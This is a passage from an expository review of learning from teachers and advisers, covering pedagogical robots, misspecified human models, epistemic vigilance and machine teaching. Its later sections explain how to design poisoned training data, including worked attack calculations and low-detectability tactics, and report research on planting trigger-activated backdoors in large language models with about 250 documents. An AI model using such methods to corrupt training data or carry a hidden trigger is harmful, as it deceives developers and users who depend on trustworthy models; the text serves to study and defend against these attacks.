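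Literal and pedagogical robots then guessed the rules from these moves. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogical robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogical robot will do better than the literal one with people who are trying to teach, but the literal robot did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogical robot's model of people was a credible one, since it came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same participants.

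One explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogical model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who were pedagogical 70% of the time, the pedagogical robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, but it was still ahead of the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified, and those departures hurt the pedagogical robot more.

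Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogical robot a blend of the two models of people that predicted the teachers' moves far more accurately, but the robot inferred the rules no better. They explain this with a small example of nine observed actions, each with one of two possible goals. One model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that the other model does, but has a lower chance of identifying all nine goals (0.125 against 0.148). It is better at predicting an action that would reveal the goal anyway, and worse at predicting the ambiguous one.

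They suggest building robots that are easier to teach, instead of robots that expect better teaching. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) studies a related problem, in which two teachers take turns and neither sees what the other has taught. Each teacher's picture of the learner goes out of date, so the teacher spends rounds on things the learner already knows. In the remedy it studies, the learner tells the teacher what it has understood. That could speed up learning without requiring the learner to trust anyone more.

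### What the theorem leaves out

The ranking depends on the teacher and learner sharing payoffs, so it doesn't cover hostile teachers. A hostile teacher who adapts to the literal learner lowers that learner's payoff, and the middle inequality fails. Against the hostile teacher in the photo example, the sceptic does best and the literal learner beats the pedagogical one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this order elsewhere.

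It also ranks the outcomes without measuring the gaps between them. Suppose the first of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's two block shapes is the goal 30% of the time, and the person and the robot gain a point for each block they place correctly and lose one for each mistake. When the person puts a block at the side, the literal robot raises its probability for the first shape only to 0.46, so it builds the second. It averages 1.4 points whether or not the person is trying to teach. The pedagogical robot averages 2 points with a person who is trying to teach and 1.3 with one who isn't. Milli and Dragan's ranking holds, but a designer who picks the pedagogical robot gains 0.6 of a point if the person is teaching and loses 0.1 if not.

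Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address the worry about wrong assumptions by arguing that a pedagogical robot responds more to what the person does, so the person has more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This argument is reasonable where the alternative is a robot that nobody can correct. It is weaker where people act without meaning anything by it, because the robot will respond to those actions too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also assume a nearly perfectly rational person in their proof that the robot becomes certain of the goal.

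The theorem compares only two robots, and a third that hedges between their assumptions can do nearly as well as either. In the photo example, a learner who considers helpful and literal teachers equally likely has a loss of 0.39 with the helpful teacher and 0.70 with the literal one. Both losses are within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, built a learner of this kind for a search task. The system tries to find a target word by asking whether other words are relevant. A naive teacher judges each word only by its relevance. A planning teacher considers what the system will ask next, and may say yes to an irrelevant word if that steers the search toward the target. In simulations with 100 candidate words, a system built for a planning teacher did very well with one, but with a naive teacher it did markedly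 worse than an ordinary system. A third system combined the two models of the teacher and learned from the answers how much weight to give each. It did about as well with each teacher as the system built for that teacher.

Ten students and researchers then played the teacher for 20 target words each. The mixed system did better than the one that took every answer at face value, and the difference was significant after 12 questions. Milli and Dragan's blended model showed no such benefit. The tasks differ too much to say why, but Peltola and colleagues' system could adjust its weights to each person over many answers, whereas Milli and Dragan's blend was fixed. Neither study included a teacher who wanted the learner to fail.

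### Learning from a teacher's choices, good and bad

Yuan and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with a teacher-aware learner, which also considers the examples the teacher rejected. The tasks included classifying images, simplifying equations and inferring the rewards on a map, and at each step the teacher picked one example from a random batch of 20. With a helpful teacher, the ordinary learner improved somewhat faster than it did on random examples, and the teacher-aware learner improved much faster still. The teacher-aware learner needed to see only one rejected example at each step to gain an advantage.

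In a test with human teachers, twenty university students each taught both kinds of learner which squares on a five-by-five map were good or bad, by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner learned significantly more on every map, though not as much as it did from a programmed teacher. When the researchers replaced the students with a program that picked arrows at random, the benefit disappeared. They think the learner was inferring too much from random choices, the same error that produced the pedagogical learner's 0.76 in the photo example.

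The hostile teacher always picked the least helpful example in the batch, with its correct label. The ordinary learner barely improved. The researchers configured the teacher-aware learner for a hostile teacher by reversing the sign of the parameter that represents the teacher's preference for helpful examples. This learner kept learning steadily.

This looks like a better outcome than the sceptic gets, since the sceptic learns nothing from a hostile teacher's red cup. The outcomes differ because the teachers have different amounts of freedom. In the photo example, a hostile teacher can show the same photo whatever the goal is, so the learner can infer nothing from the choice. Yuan and colleagues' teacher had to choose from a random batch, and which example it rated least helpful depended on what it was trying to hide. It also planned for an ordinary learner. A hostile teacher who knew that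 the learner was reading its choices in reverse could have chosen differently.

Knowing the teacher's intentions therefore helped the learner a great deal in these experiments, but the learner didn't have to discover them. In terms of the photo example, the researchers set t to the right value.

### Examples that are simply wrong

All of these teachers except Peltola and colleagues' planning teacher use true examples or honest labels. Ouyang and Frank suspect that wrong labels do the most harm to a learner who expects help. They didn't test this, but the photo example supports it.

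Suppose the goal is "any cup" and a mistaken teacher shows a photo of the red ball. Every learner in the table of losses would rule out the true goal and have an infinite loss, because none of them allows for mistakes. Now suppose the learners expect 6.6% of photos not to fit the goal, which is the error rate that Ouyang and Frank found in people's labels. After seeing the red ball, the literal learner gives "any cup" a probability of 0.12, for a loss of 2.15, and the pedagogical learner gives it 0.08, for a loss of 2.55. The pedagogical learner does worse because the red ball is the photo it would most expect from a teacher whose goal is "anything red", so it is slower to suspect a mistake.

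Tolerating mistakes can slow learning. When Ouyang and Frank made their literal learner extremely tolerant of wrong labels, it hardly changed its beliefs, and the pedagogical learner built on it gained no advantage. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a naive learner, which rules out any concept that seems to conflict with an example, and a prudent one, which allows for errors. Here the errors are the learner's own slips in checking examples against concepts, but a single slip, like a wrong label, can permanently eliminate the right answer. Deliberately corrupted examples are harder to guard against than either kind of accidental error.

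### How wrong can a model of the teacher be?

No learner has a perfect model of its teacher, but when the two are cooperating, small errors in that model often cause only small errors in the learner's conclusions. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, studied a teacher and a learner who recalculate what to expect of each other after every example. The learner converged on the right answer considerably faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner. The researchers also tested pairs whose assumptions differed slightly, and concluded that this kind of cooperation is robust. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) proves a stability result for partners whose beliefs differ.

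Wang and colleagues assume that every example has some chance of appearing under every hypothesis. The photo example breaks this condition. In it, a robot that has reasoned all the way to the stable solution has a loss of 0 with the teacher it expects and an infinite loss with a literal teacher. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) finds a comparable weakness in groups whose members learn from a selection of what others did before them. If members are wrong about how the selection works, they may treat a missing observation as proof of a particular action, and even arbitrarily small errors about the selection can destroy learning.

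*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that when robots learn goals from human demonstrations, assuming a wrong model of human behaviour harms learning far more than the person's irrationality does. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a better one. A robot that assumes the person has foresight concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

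In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that tiny errors in a robot's model of a person can, in principle, make it badly misjudge that person's goal. They prove that for any set of demonstrations in which the actions vary continuously, like the thrust of an engine, there is a possible person who would be likely to produce them and who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts. Yet the robot's estimate of this person's goal would have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person is contrived, however, and departs from the model only at the precise actions in the data.

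Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming that the probabilities of actions change smoothly with the goal, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if increasing a reward has made an action less likely, increasing it further can't make that action more likely again. The expected squared error in the inferred goal is then at most 2/c times the average gap between the model and the person, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving that gap halves the upper limit on the error.

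The researchers tested the idea on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft and the robot has to infer where the landing pad is. Ten people played, and they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers changed the robot's model of the player from near-perfect to more like these people, the robot's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. Small errors in the model did not appear to cause large errors in the estimate. This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number.

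Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between two sets of numbers, since two goals can be close by that measure yet rank every course of action in opposite orders, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. Using a measure based on how goals rank courses of action, they prove that the standard models of human behaviour give no guarantee against even arbitrarily small errors. If the robot is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, there is always some goal it would get badly wrong. These are worst cases over all possible goals, and they note that ruling out some goals in advance might avoid them.

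A common error is to misjudge how noisily people pursue their goals. The robot can be completely wrong about this and still rank courses of action correctly, provided that it has enough data and the rest of its model is right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why in a similar model, where misjudging the noise only rescales the inferred goal. It also shows that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, what the robot learns carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would.

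The guarantees are weaker when the demonstrator is still learning the task. Hong and colleagues simulated half-trained players of the landing game and found that errors stayed in proportion. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that, in general, if a robot assumes only that a person's choices improve over time, watching them reveals no more than which action they prefer in each situation. The robot needs to know more than that to act well somewhere new, which requires a stronger assumption about how the person chooses.

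## Weighing a speaker's motives and incentives

People often judge how helpful a speaker will be by what the speaker stands to gain. If a friend and a salesperson on commission recommend the same credit card, most people will believe the friend more.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that epistemic vigilance, the ability to filter out misinformation, probably evolved alongside human communication. Vigilance towards a speaker involves judging their competence and motivation. These resemble knowledgeability and helpfulness in the models of epistemic trust, but Sperber and colleagues stress that both depend on the situation. In their example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

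Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians pass close to strangers without worrying, partly because everyone watches where others are going. They pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

Some psychologists think that people believe first and check later, if at all. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a monishna was. Later experiments by other researchers used statements that would matter to a listener if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good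 father", and found that people did not automatically accept them.

### Why communication might need vigilance

Sperber and colleagues also argue that communication would not last without vigilance. Their argument builds on one that Sperber published in 2001:

1. People depend heavily on what others tell them.
2. Other people are mistaken no more often than the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't. Honest mistakes alone would therefore not make it unwise to believe everyone.
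3. Speakers' interests overlap with listeners' interests but rarely match them exactly. Speakers talk in order to have some effect on the listener, and a falsehood sometimes achieves this better than the truth.
4. If listeners believed everything, misinformation could reduce, cancel or even reverse what they gain from listening.
5. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. Listeners who kept losing would stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk.
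6. Human communication has lasted, so listeners must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit from it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony* (2013), points out that this step can be read in two ways. On one reading, unchecked lying would leave people worse off for listening, so communication needs vigilance to survive. On the other, it would only make listening less beneficial, so vigilance is useful but communication could survive without it.

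Suppose a listener gains 1 point by believing a true statement and loses 3 by believing a false one. A listener who believes everyone then gains on average as long as fewer than a quarter of statements are false. The argument depends on how often people would lie if nobody were vigilant, which is hard to measure when everyone is already vigilant.

### A model of advice with a motive

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built a mathematical model of how a listener should allow for a speaker's motives. The speaker values a mix of two rewards:

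speaker's value = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, which ranges from 0 (the speaker cares only about personal gain) to 1 (the speaker cares only about the listener). The speaker tends to give whatever advice would produce the most value if a naive listener followed it. A vigilant listener knows this and uses Bayes' rule to infer from the advice how good the recommended option is.

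A selfish speaker in this model wants the listener to take a particular action and will tell the truth if the truth is persuasive, unlike the hostile teacher in the photo example, who needs the listener to be wrong.

Consider a simplified version with two credit cards, each with an even chance of saving a customer $150 and otherwise saving nothing. An adviser knows what each card would save and recommends whichever is worth more to the adviser, tossing a coin if they are equal. Card A may also pay the adviser a bonus. Before hearing any advice, the customer thinks card A has a 1/4 probability of being the better one, since that requires A to save money and B not to.

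If there is no bonus, a recommendation of card A raises the probability that A is the better card for the customer from 1/4 to 1/2. A small bonus makes the adviser choose A whenever the two cards are equally good for the customer, so the recommendation raises the probability only to 1/3. A large enough bonus makes the adviser recommend A even when B is better. The customer then learns nothing from the advice, and the probability stays at 1/4.

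The bonus is large enough when (1 − λ) × bonus is more than λ × $150. The threshold is about $17 for a stranger with λ = 0.1, $150 for a neighbour with λ = 0.5 and $1,350 for a close friend with λ = 0.9. The table gives the probability that card A is better, given that the adviser recommends it.

| Bonus to the adviser | Stranger | Neighbour | Close friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
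| $10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $100 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| $1,000 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

This effect is called explaining away. The stranger might have recommended card A because it was better or because recommending it paid a bonus. A $1,000 bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation stops being evidence about the card.

Sharing the bonus reverses the effect. If the adviser and the customer split the $1,000, the customer receives $500, which is more than card B could save. Card A is then the better choice whatever else it offers, so even a completely selfish adviser gives good advice by recommending it.

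### Testing the model on people

In a first study by Oktar and colleagues, 77 US adults imagined someone recommending a credit card. They thought less of the card as the recommender's referral bonus grew, and they rated it as worse than other cards when the recommender was a stranger who stood to gain a lot.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analyses for both before collecting the data. In the first, 626 US adults considered advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. The credit card group imagined recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner, with each adviser receiving a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated their agreement that the card was a much better choice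 for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was.

People believed benevolent advisers more and well-paid advisers less, and payment mattered less when the adviser was benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicines. The model fit individuals' ratings less closely, with a median correlation of 0.74.

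These correlations don't show that people reason as the model does. A simple rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from their benevolence, explained the same share of the variation in people's answers (about 32%) without the model's three fitted parameters. The model did better only at predicting how much each increase in the incentive would change people's answers.

The second experiment, with 555 US adults, distinguished between the two explanations by having the adviser and listener both benefit. In one scenario they split the referral bonus, in another houses with high commissions also came at steep discounts, and in the third drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. People now believed the advice more as the incentive grew. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while the simple rule's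 correlated negatively, at −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

The paper acknowledges that people could still be using two simple rules, one for shared rewards and one for separate rewards. Receiving half of a referral bonus also makes a card more valuable whoever recommends it, so someone who ignored the adviser would still have rated the card more highly as the bonus grew. The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically distrust paid advice, but weaker evidence that they work out why the adviser is recommending something.

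Both experiments also made vigilance easy. The advice was imaginary, participants knew the exact incentive, and they reported a belief without having to act on it. They saw all four incentives for each adviser, which made the incentive hard to overlook. In the second experiment, the researchers explained how the rewards were linked and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand.

Other studies are less artificial in some of these ways. *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* describes an online task in which one player answered questions and then advised another player on the same questions. Competition between them encouraged dishonest advice and made the second player less influenced by the first. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, adapted the rectangle game to include informants with different intentions and found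 limits to how well people reason about random or deliberately misleading clues. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) argue that AI systems need similar tests because they increasingly act on people's behalf.

### The case against vigilance

People are barely better than chance at noticing lies, which is worse than one might expect if they are vigilant. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who distinguished lies from truths without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognizing 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

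Liars give few reliable signs that they are lying. Michaelian cites a survey covering 75 countries in which 64% of people said that liars look away. Of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars looked away more, six found that truth-tellers did, and 35 found no relationship.

Judging people's honesty by their demeanour can be less accurate than believing everything they say. Suppose that 5% of everyday statements are lies, and that a listener recognizes lies and truths at the rates Bond and DePaulo found. The listener would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time. Only about 6% of the statements the first listener rejected would be lies.

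Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception but argues that they rarely catch it, and that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Lying can damage a person's reputation, it makes most people uncomfortable, and it takes effort, because a liar has to suppress the truth and keep the story consistent. On this view, listeners can believe people by default and become suspicious only when someone behaves oddly. Michaelian suggests that a few obvious liars may explain why people detect lies at slightly better than chance. If 8% of statements were obvious lies and judges guessed about the rest, they would be right 54% of the time.

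Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, agrees that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance aims at the truth. According to Shieber, the case for epistemic vigilance tacitly assumes that accuracy is the only purpose vigilance could serve. If vigilance served that purpose, people would be good at judging honesty and competence. Besides the research on lie detection, Shieber cites studies in which people judged politicians' competence from photographs. These judgements predicted election results, although people can't tell from a face how intelligent someone is. Shieber concludes that voters were responding to superficial features.

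People are much better at judging status. When they looked at photographs of pairs of employees, their judgements of who ranked higher had a correlation of 0.71 with actual rank. Shieber therefore proposes "Machiavellian vigilance", in which people monitor each other mainly to protect or improve their own social standing. This would also explain why people are often keener to talk than to listen, which would be odd if they talked mainly to gather information.

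The evidence on status is convincing within limits, but people can pay attention to both status and truth. The eagerness to talk also fits Sperber and colleagues' account, in which speakers talk to influence others. The photographs show only that people judge competence badly when they have almost no information.

### Judging the circumstances

In 2010, Sperber and colleagues accepted that people are bad at detecting lies from demeanour, but argued that listeners have better ways to protect themselves. Listeners can check whether a claim fits what they already know. For example, someone who thinks Gil is a doctor will notice a conflict if Lucy says he is 22, because medical training takes years, and will doubt either Lucy or their own belief. Listeners can also consider the speaker's reputation, although Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that people often pass on reputations without being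 able to check them. Finally, listeners can consider what the speaker stands to gain.

Knowing what the speaker stands to gain can make lies very easy to detect. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, asked 32 students to describe a high school course they had loved or hated. Each student could tell the truth or lie, but one choice meant watching a clock for another 15 minutes. All 32 avoided the clock, and half had to lie to do so. Other students then judged who was lying.

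| What the judges had to go on | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Silent video of the speaker | 51% |
| Video of the speaker with sound | 58% |
| The speaker's incentive | 97% |
| The speaker's incentive and silent video | 76% |

The judges who knew only the incentive were almost always right. Those who also saw the silent video did worse, because some relied on useless signs in the speaker's behaviour instead of the incentive. People can therefore use incentives very well but don't always do so. The experiment made incentives unusually informative because every speaker followed them, whereas in ordinary life many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

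People also discover most real lies in ways these experiments leave out. In research cited by Bond and colleagues, people who described how they had discovered lies mostly mentioned information from other people, confessions and physical evidence, and only rarely the liar's behavior or speech.

Michaelian agrees that people often discover lies afterwards and that this discourages lying, but he counts such discoveries as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. He takes vigilance to mean detecting a lie as someone tells it, so the dispute is partly about how to define the term. *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), a reply to Michaelian, argues that vigilance produces much of speakers' honesty. Vigilant hearers may catch few lies because few people try to lie to them, just as a shop with good security may catch few thieves because few people try to steal.

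The evidence doesn't settle how much of people's honesty comes from fear of being found out. Sperber and colleagues infer from the survival of communication that listeners must be vigilant. Michaelian starts from the same fact but infers that lying must be rare, since listeners are so bad at catching lies. There is better evidence about what listeners can do. They are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, but they take incentives into account when they know about them.

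That kind of vigilance does little to hinder learning when the speaker has nothing to gain. In the credit card example, the customer can learn as much from an unpaid stranger as from an unpaid friend. The customer is misled most when the adviser hides the bonus. If a stranger hides a $1,000 bonus, the customer puts the probability that card A is better at 1/2, when it should be 1/4. If the stranger discloses the bonus but passes for a close friend, the customer's estimate is 1/3, which is still too high.

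## Designing training data to mislead an algorithm

An algorithm's response to misleading examples is easier to predict than a person's, because anyone who knows how the algorithm learns can test a training set and see what model it produces. Machine teaching uses this predictability. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines it as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model, which is the model the teacher wants the algorithm to learn.

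A few well-chosen examples can replace a great many random ones. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that must find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where the right answer is "no" for every number below the cut-off and "yes" for the rest. To locate the cut-off to within 0.001, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to give it only two examples, one just below the cut-off and one just above.

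### Teaching as a two-level problem

Machine teaching is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

- The teacher chooses the data that minimise the distance between the trained model and the target, plus the cost of the data.
- The trained model is whatever the learner's own training produces from those data.

The teacher's effort might be measured by the number of examples or by the work of preparing them. The teacher controls the algorithm only through its training data.

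The target in this problem can be a bad one. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) use the same two levels to describe data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data. The attacker looks for the data that minimises risk plus effort. Risk measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and effort measures how much the attacker has changed the data.

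In one test, a program learned to predict the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted it to rely almost entirely on alcohol content. Changing each wine's measurements just enough to fit that target took a total effort of 515, while solving the two-level problem achieved the same result with 370.

In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) built a single procedure that a teacher can use either to correct a model's wrong predictions or to cause new ones.

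### One example that teaches or misleads

Ridge regression, a common way of fitting a line to data, is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the learner fits y = θx and has to find θ. It chooses the θ that minimises:

sum of (θx − y)² + penalty × θ²

The first part rewards a close fit. The second pulls θ towards 0, which stops the learner from reacting too strongly to a few noisy examples. The solution is:

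θ = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + penalty)

Suppose the true value of θ is 1 and the penalty is 1. If a teacher shows the true example (1, 1), the learner concludes that θ is 1/2. A teacher who knows about the penalty can compensate by showing (1, 2), which gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1. An attacker who wants the learner to believe θ is −1 does the same calculation and shows (1, −2).

| Training example | On the true line? | θ learned with penalty 1 | θ learned with penalty 0 |
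|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | No | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −2) | No | −1 | −2 |
| (10, 10) | Yes | 0.99 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | Yes | 0.01 | 1 |

The helpful teacher's example is false because the true line passes through (1, 1). Zhu and colleagues distinguish honest teachers, who must give the correct label, from lying teachers, who can give any label. They note that lying to human students may raise ethical questions. An honest teacher can get close to the target by showing (10, 10).

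An attacker limited to true examples can still mislead the learner. After seeing only (0.1, 0.1), the learner concludes that y hardly depends on x. True examples can hold θ anywhere between 0 and 1, though they can't make it negative. Without the penalty, the learner would get the right answer from any true example in the table, so selected true examples can mislead it only because the penalty makes it cautious. That caution is still useful when honest data are noisy.

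Liu and Zhu (2015) proved in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* that one well-chosen example is also enough to teach ridge regression its target exactly, however many numbers the target contains, if the model has no constant term.

### Knowledge, budget and detectability

The table also shows what happens when the teacher is wrong about the learner. If the teacher believes the penalty is 1 but it is really 0, the learner infers 2 instead of 1 from the helpful example (1, 2), and −2 instead of −1 from the attacker's example. But an attacker who only wanted the learner to infer that y falls as x rises has still succeeded. Attackers can often accept a wide range of results, so they may need to know less about the learner than a helpful teacher does.

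Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher with partial knowledge can probe the learner by giving it a few examples, asking for a prediction and working out the learner's penalty from the answer. A learner that knew which penalty its teacher had assumed could also correct for the teacher's mistake.

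So far the attacker has supplied all the data. Suppose instead the learner, with penalty 1, already has nine honest examples, all (1, 1), from which it would learn θ = 0.9. To make it learn θ = −1 by adding one example with x = 1, the attacker needs (9 + y)/11 = −1, so y = −20. That example would be easy to spot among nine with y = 1.

The attacker can use less extreme values by adding more examples or by changing x.

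| What the attacker can do | What it takes to bring θ down to −1 |
|---|---|
| Add one example with x = 1 | y = −20 |
| Add one example with any x | y of about −8.7, at x of about 4.4 |
| Add examples with x = 1 and y no lower than −3 | 10 examples |
| Add examples with x = 1 and y no lower than −2 | 19 examples |
| Add examples with x = 1 and y no lower than −1 | Impossible |

The attack gets harder as the number of honest examples grows. With 99 honest examples instead of nine, an attacker using a single example at x = 1 would have to set y = −200.

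The form of an attack also depends on how the attacker measures effort. Mei and Zhu used records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A fitted line falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the imaginary attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters almost every year slightly. It removes about five days of ice in 1900, adds about five in 2000 and makes smaller changes in between. If effort is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the attacker does best by altering only the final year, by roughly 170 days. This second attack changes fewer days in total, but anyone who looked at the data would notice it.

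Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, extends the idea to learners that update after every example, so that each example steers the learner slightly. The attacker's objective penalises conspicuous changes at every step and missing the goal at the end. Zhu suggests that limiting an attacker's control over the learner may be a general defence.

### How much corruption a learner can survive

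Kearns and Li proved that an adversary who can replace enough of the training examples with anything at all can defeat any learner that sorts things into two classes. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the result, no algorithm can guarantee an error of e once the corrupted share reaches e/(1 + e). For an error of 10%, that share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

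The proof needs only two rules that agree on some cases and disagree on others. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules that differ only on emails containing the word "credit", which make up 10% of all email. One rule labels these emails as spam and the other doesn't. The filter is trained on 1,000 correctly labeled examples, 100 of which contain "credit". The adversary adds 100 more "credit" emails with the wrong label, so 100 of the 1,100 examples are corrupted.

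The filter's training data now contains 100 "credit" emails labelled as spam and 100 labelled as not spam. The adversary could have produced the same data if the other rule were true, so the filter can only guess. A wrong guess gives an error of 10%.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the two labels would stay evenly balanced. Just below the limit, learning is possible but slow. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the minimum number of examples grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving that distance about quadruples the number. Even the best possible algorithm therefore learns more slowly when it must withstand malicious examples.

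In principle, learners can get reasonably close to the limit. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a learner with a finite list of rules can choose one that fits nearly all the data. This works as long as the corrupted share is below some fixed fraction of e.

### Defences and what they assume

Defences against poisoning can do better than this limit only by using more information about the attacker or the data. The earlier case of nine honest examples and the attacking example (1, −20) illustrates this.

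Outlier removal relies on poisoned examples looking unusual. It would discard the attacking example, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose one just within the limit. If the learner rejects any y above 3 or below −3, one attacking example at −3 still lowers θ to 0.55, whereas a tenth honest example would have given 0.91. Outlier removal would do almost nothing against the attack that changes the lake's ice record by a few days each year.

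Strict rules also discard honest information. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. Limiting the influence of extreme values weakens the poison but also loses some of this signal, so the best limit depends on how much of the data is poisoned.

Robust estimation uses a calculation that a few bad examples can't move far. If the learner took the median of y/x instead of fitting a ridge regression, it would get 1 whatever the attacker put in the tenth example. The median gives the right answer as long as honest examples are in the majority and broadly agree, but it would also miss a real exception that only a minority of honest examples showed. Mei and Zhu warn that "robust learning" often means training on clean data to cope with corrupted inputs later. Those methods don't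 protect a learner whose training data are already poisoned.

Another approach uses a small set of trusted items that an expert has checked. Wu and colleagues' method, Debugging Using Trusted Items, looks for the fewest label changes that would make the retrained model's answers on those items match the expert's. This is machine teaching used for repair, and in the example it would directly identify the −20. The method assumes that the expert is right and that the poison affects the model's answers on the trusted items.

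Finally, a certified bound is a proof that an attack of a given size can't change the result by more than a given amount. Suppose that all ten examples have x = 1 and the learner accepts only values of y between −3 and 3. Changing one y can then move θ by at most 6/11, or 0.55. If the learner gets θ = 0.91, correcting one wrong label would leave θ positive, but correcting two might not. The guarantee holds only if the attacker changed no more labels than the learner assumed. A narrower range for y would strengthen the guarantee but reject more honest data.

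### Poisoned text in large language models

Developers first train large language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the public web. They then turn the models into assistants using smaller, more carefully chosen data, a stage called post-training. Attackers can target post-training, for example by corrupting human feedback, but the first stage is easier to reach because anyone can put text on the web.

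Much of the research concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

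In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

This differs from the ridge example, where the attack had to grow with the honest data. One likely reason is that the ridge learner combines all its evidence into a single number, so honest and poisoned examples compete. Clean web text, by contrast, almost never contains the trigger, so it gives a language model little evidence against the backdoor. The result is also compatible with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns average error, because a backdoored model can be right almost all the time and still do what the attacker wants when the trigger appears.

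Poison that affects a model's general quality behaves more like the ridge example. Halder and colleagues trained models on text with increasing shares of random corruption and measured how much worse the models' predictions of clean text became. The damage grew as a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. The poisoned share may therefore be the better measure of general damage, while the danger from a backdoor may be better measured by the number of poisoned documents.

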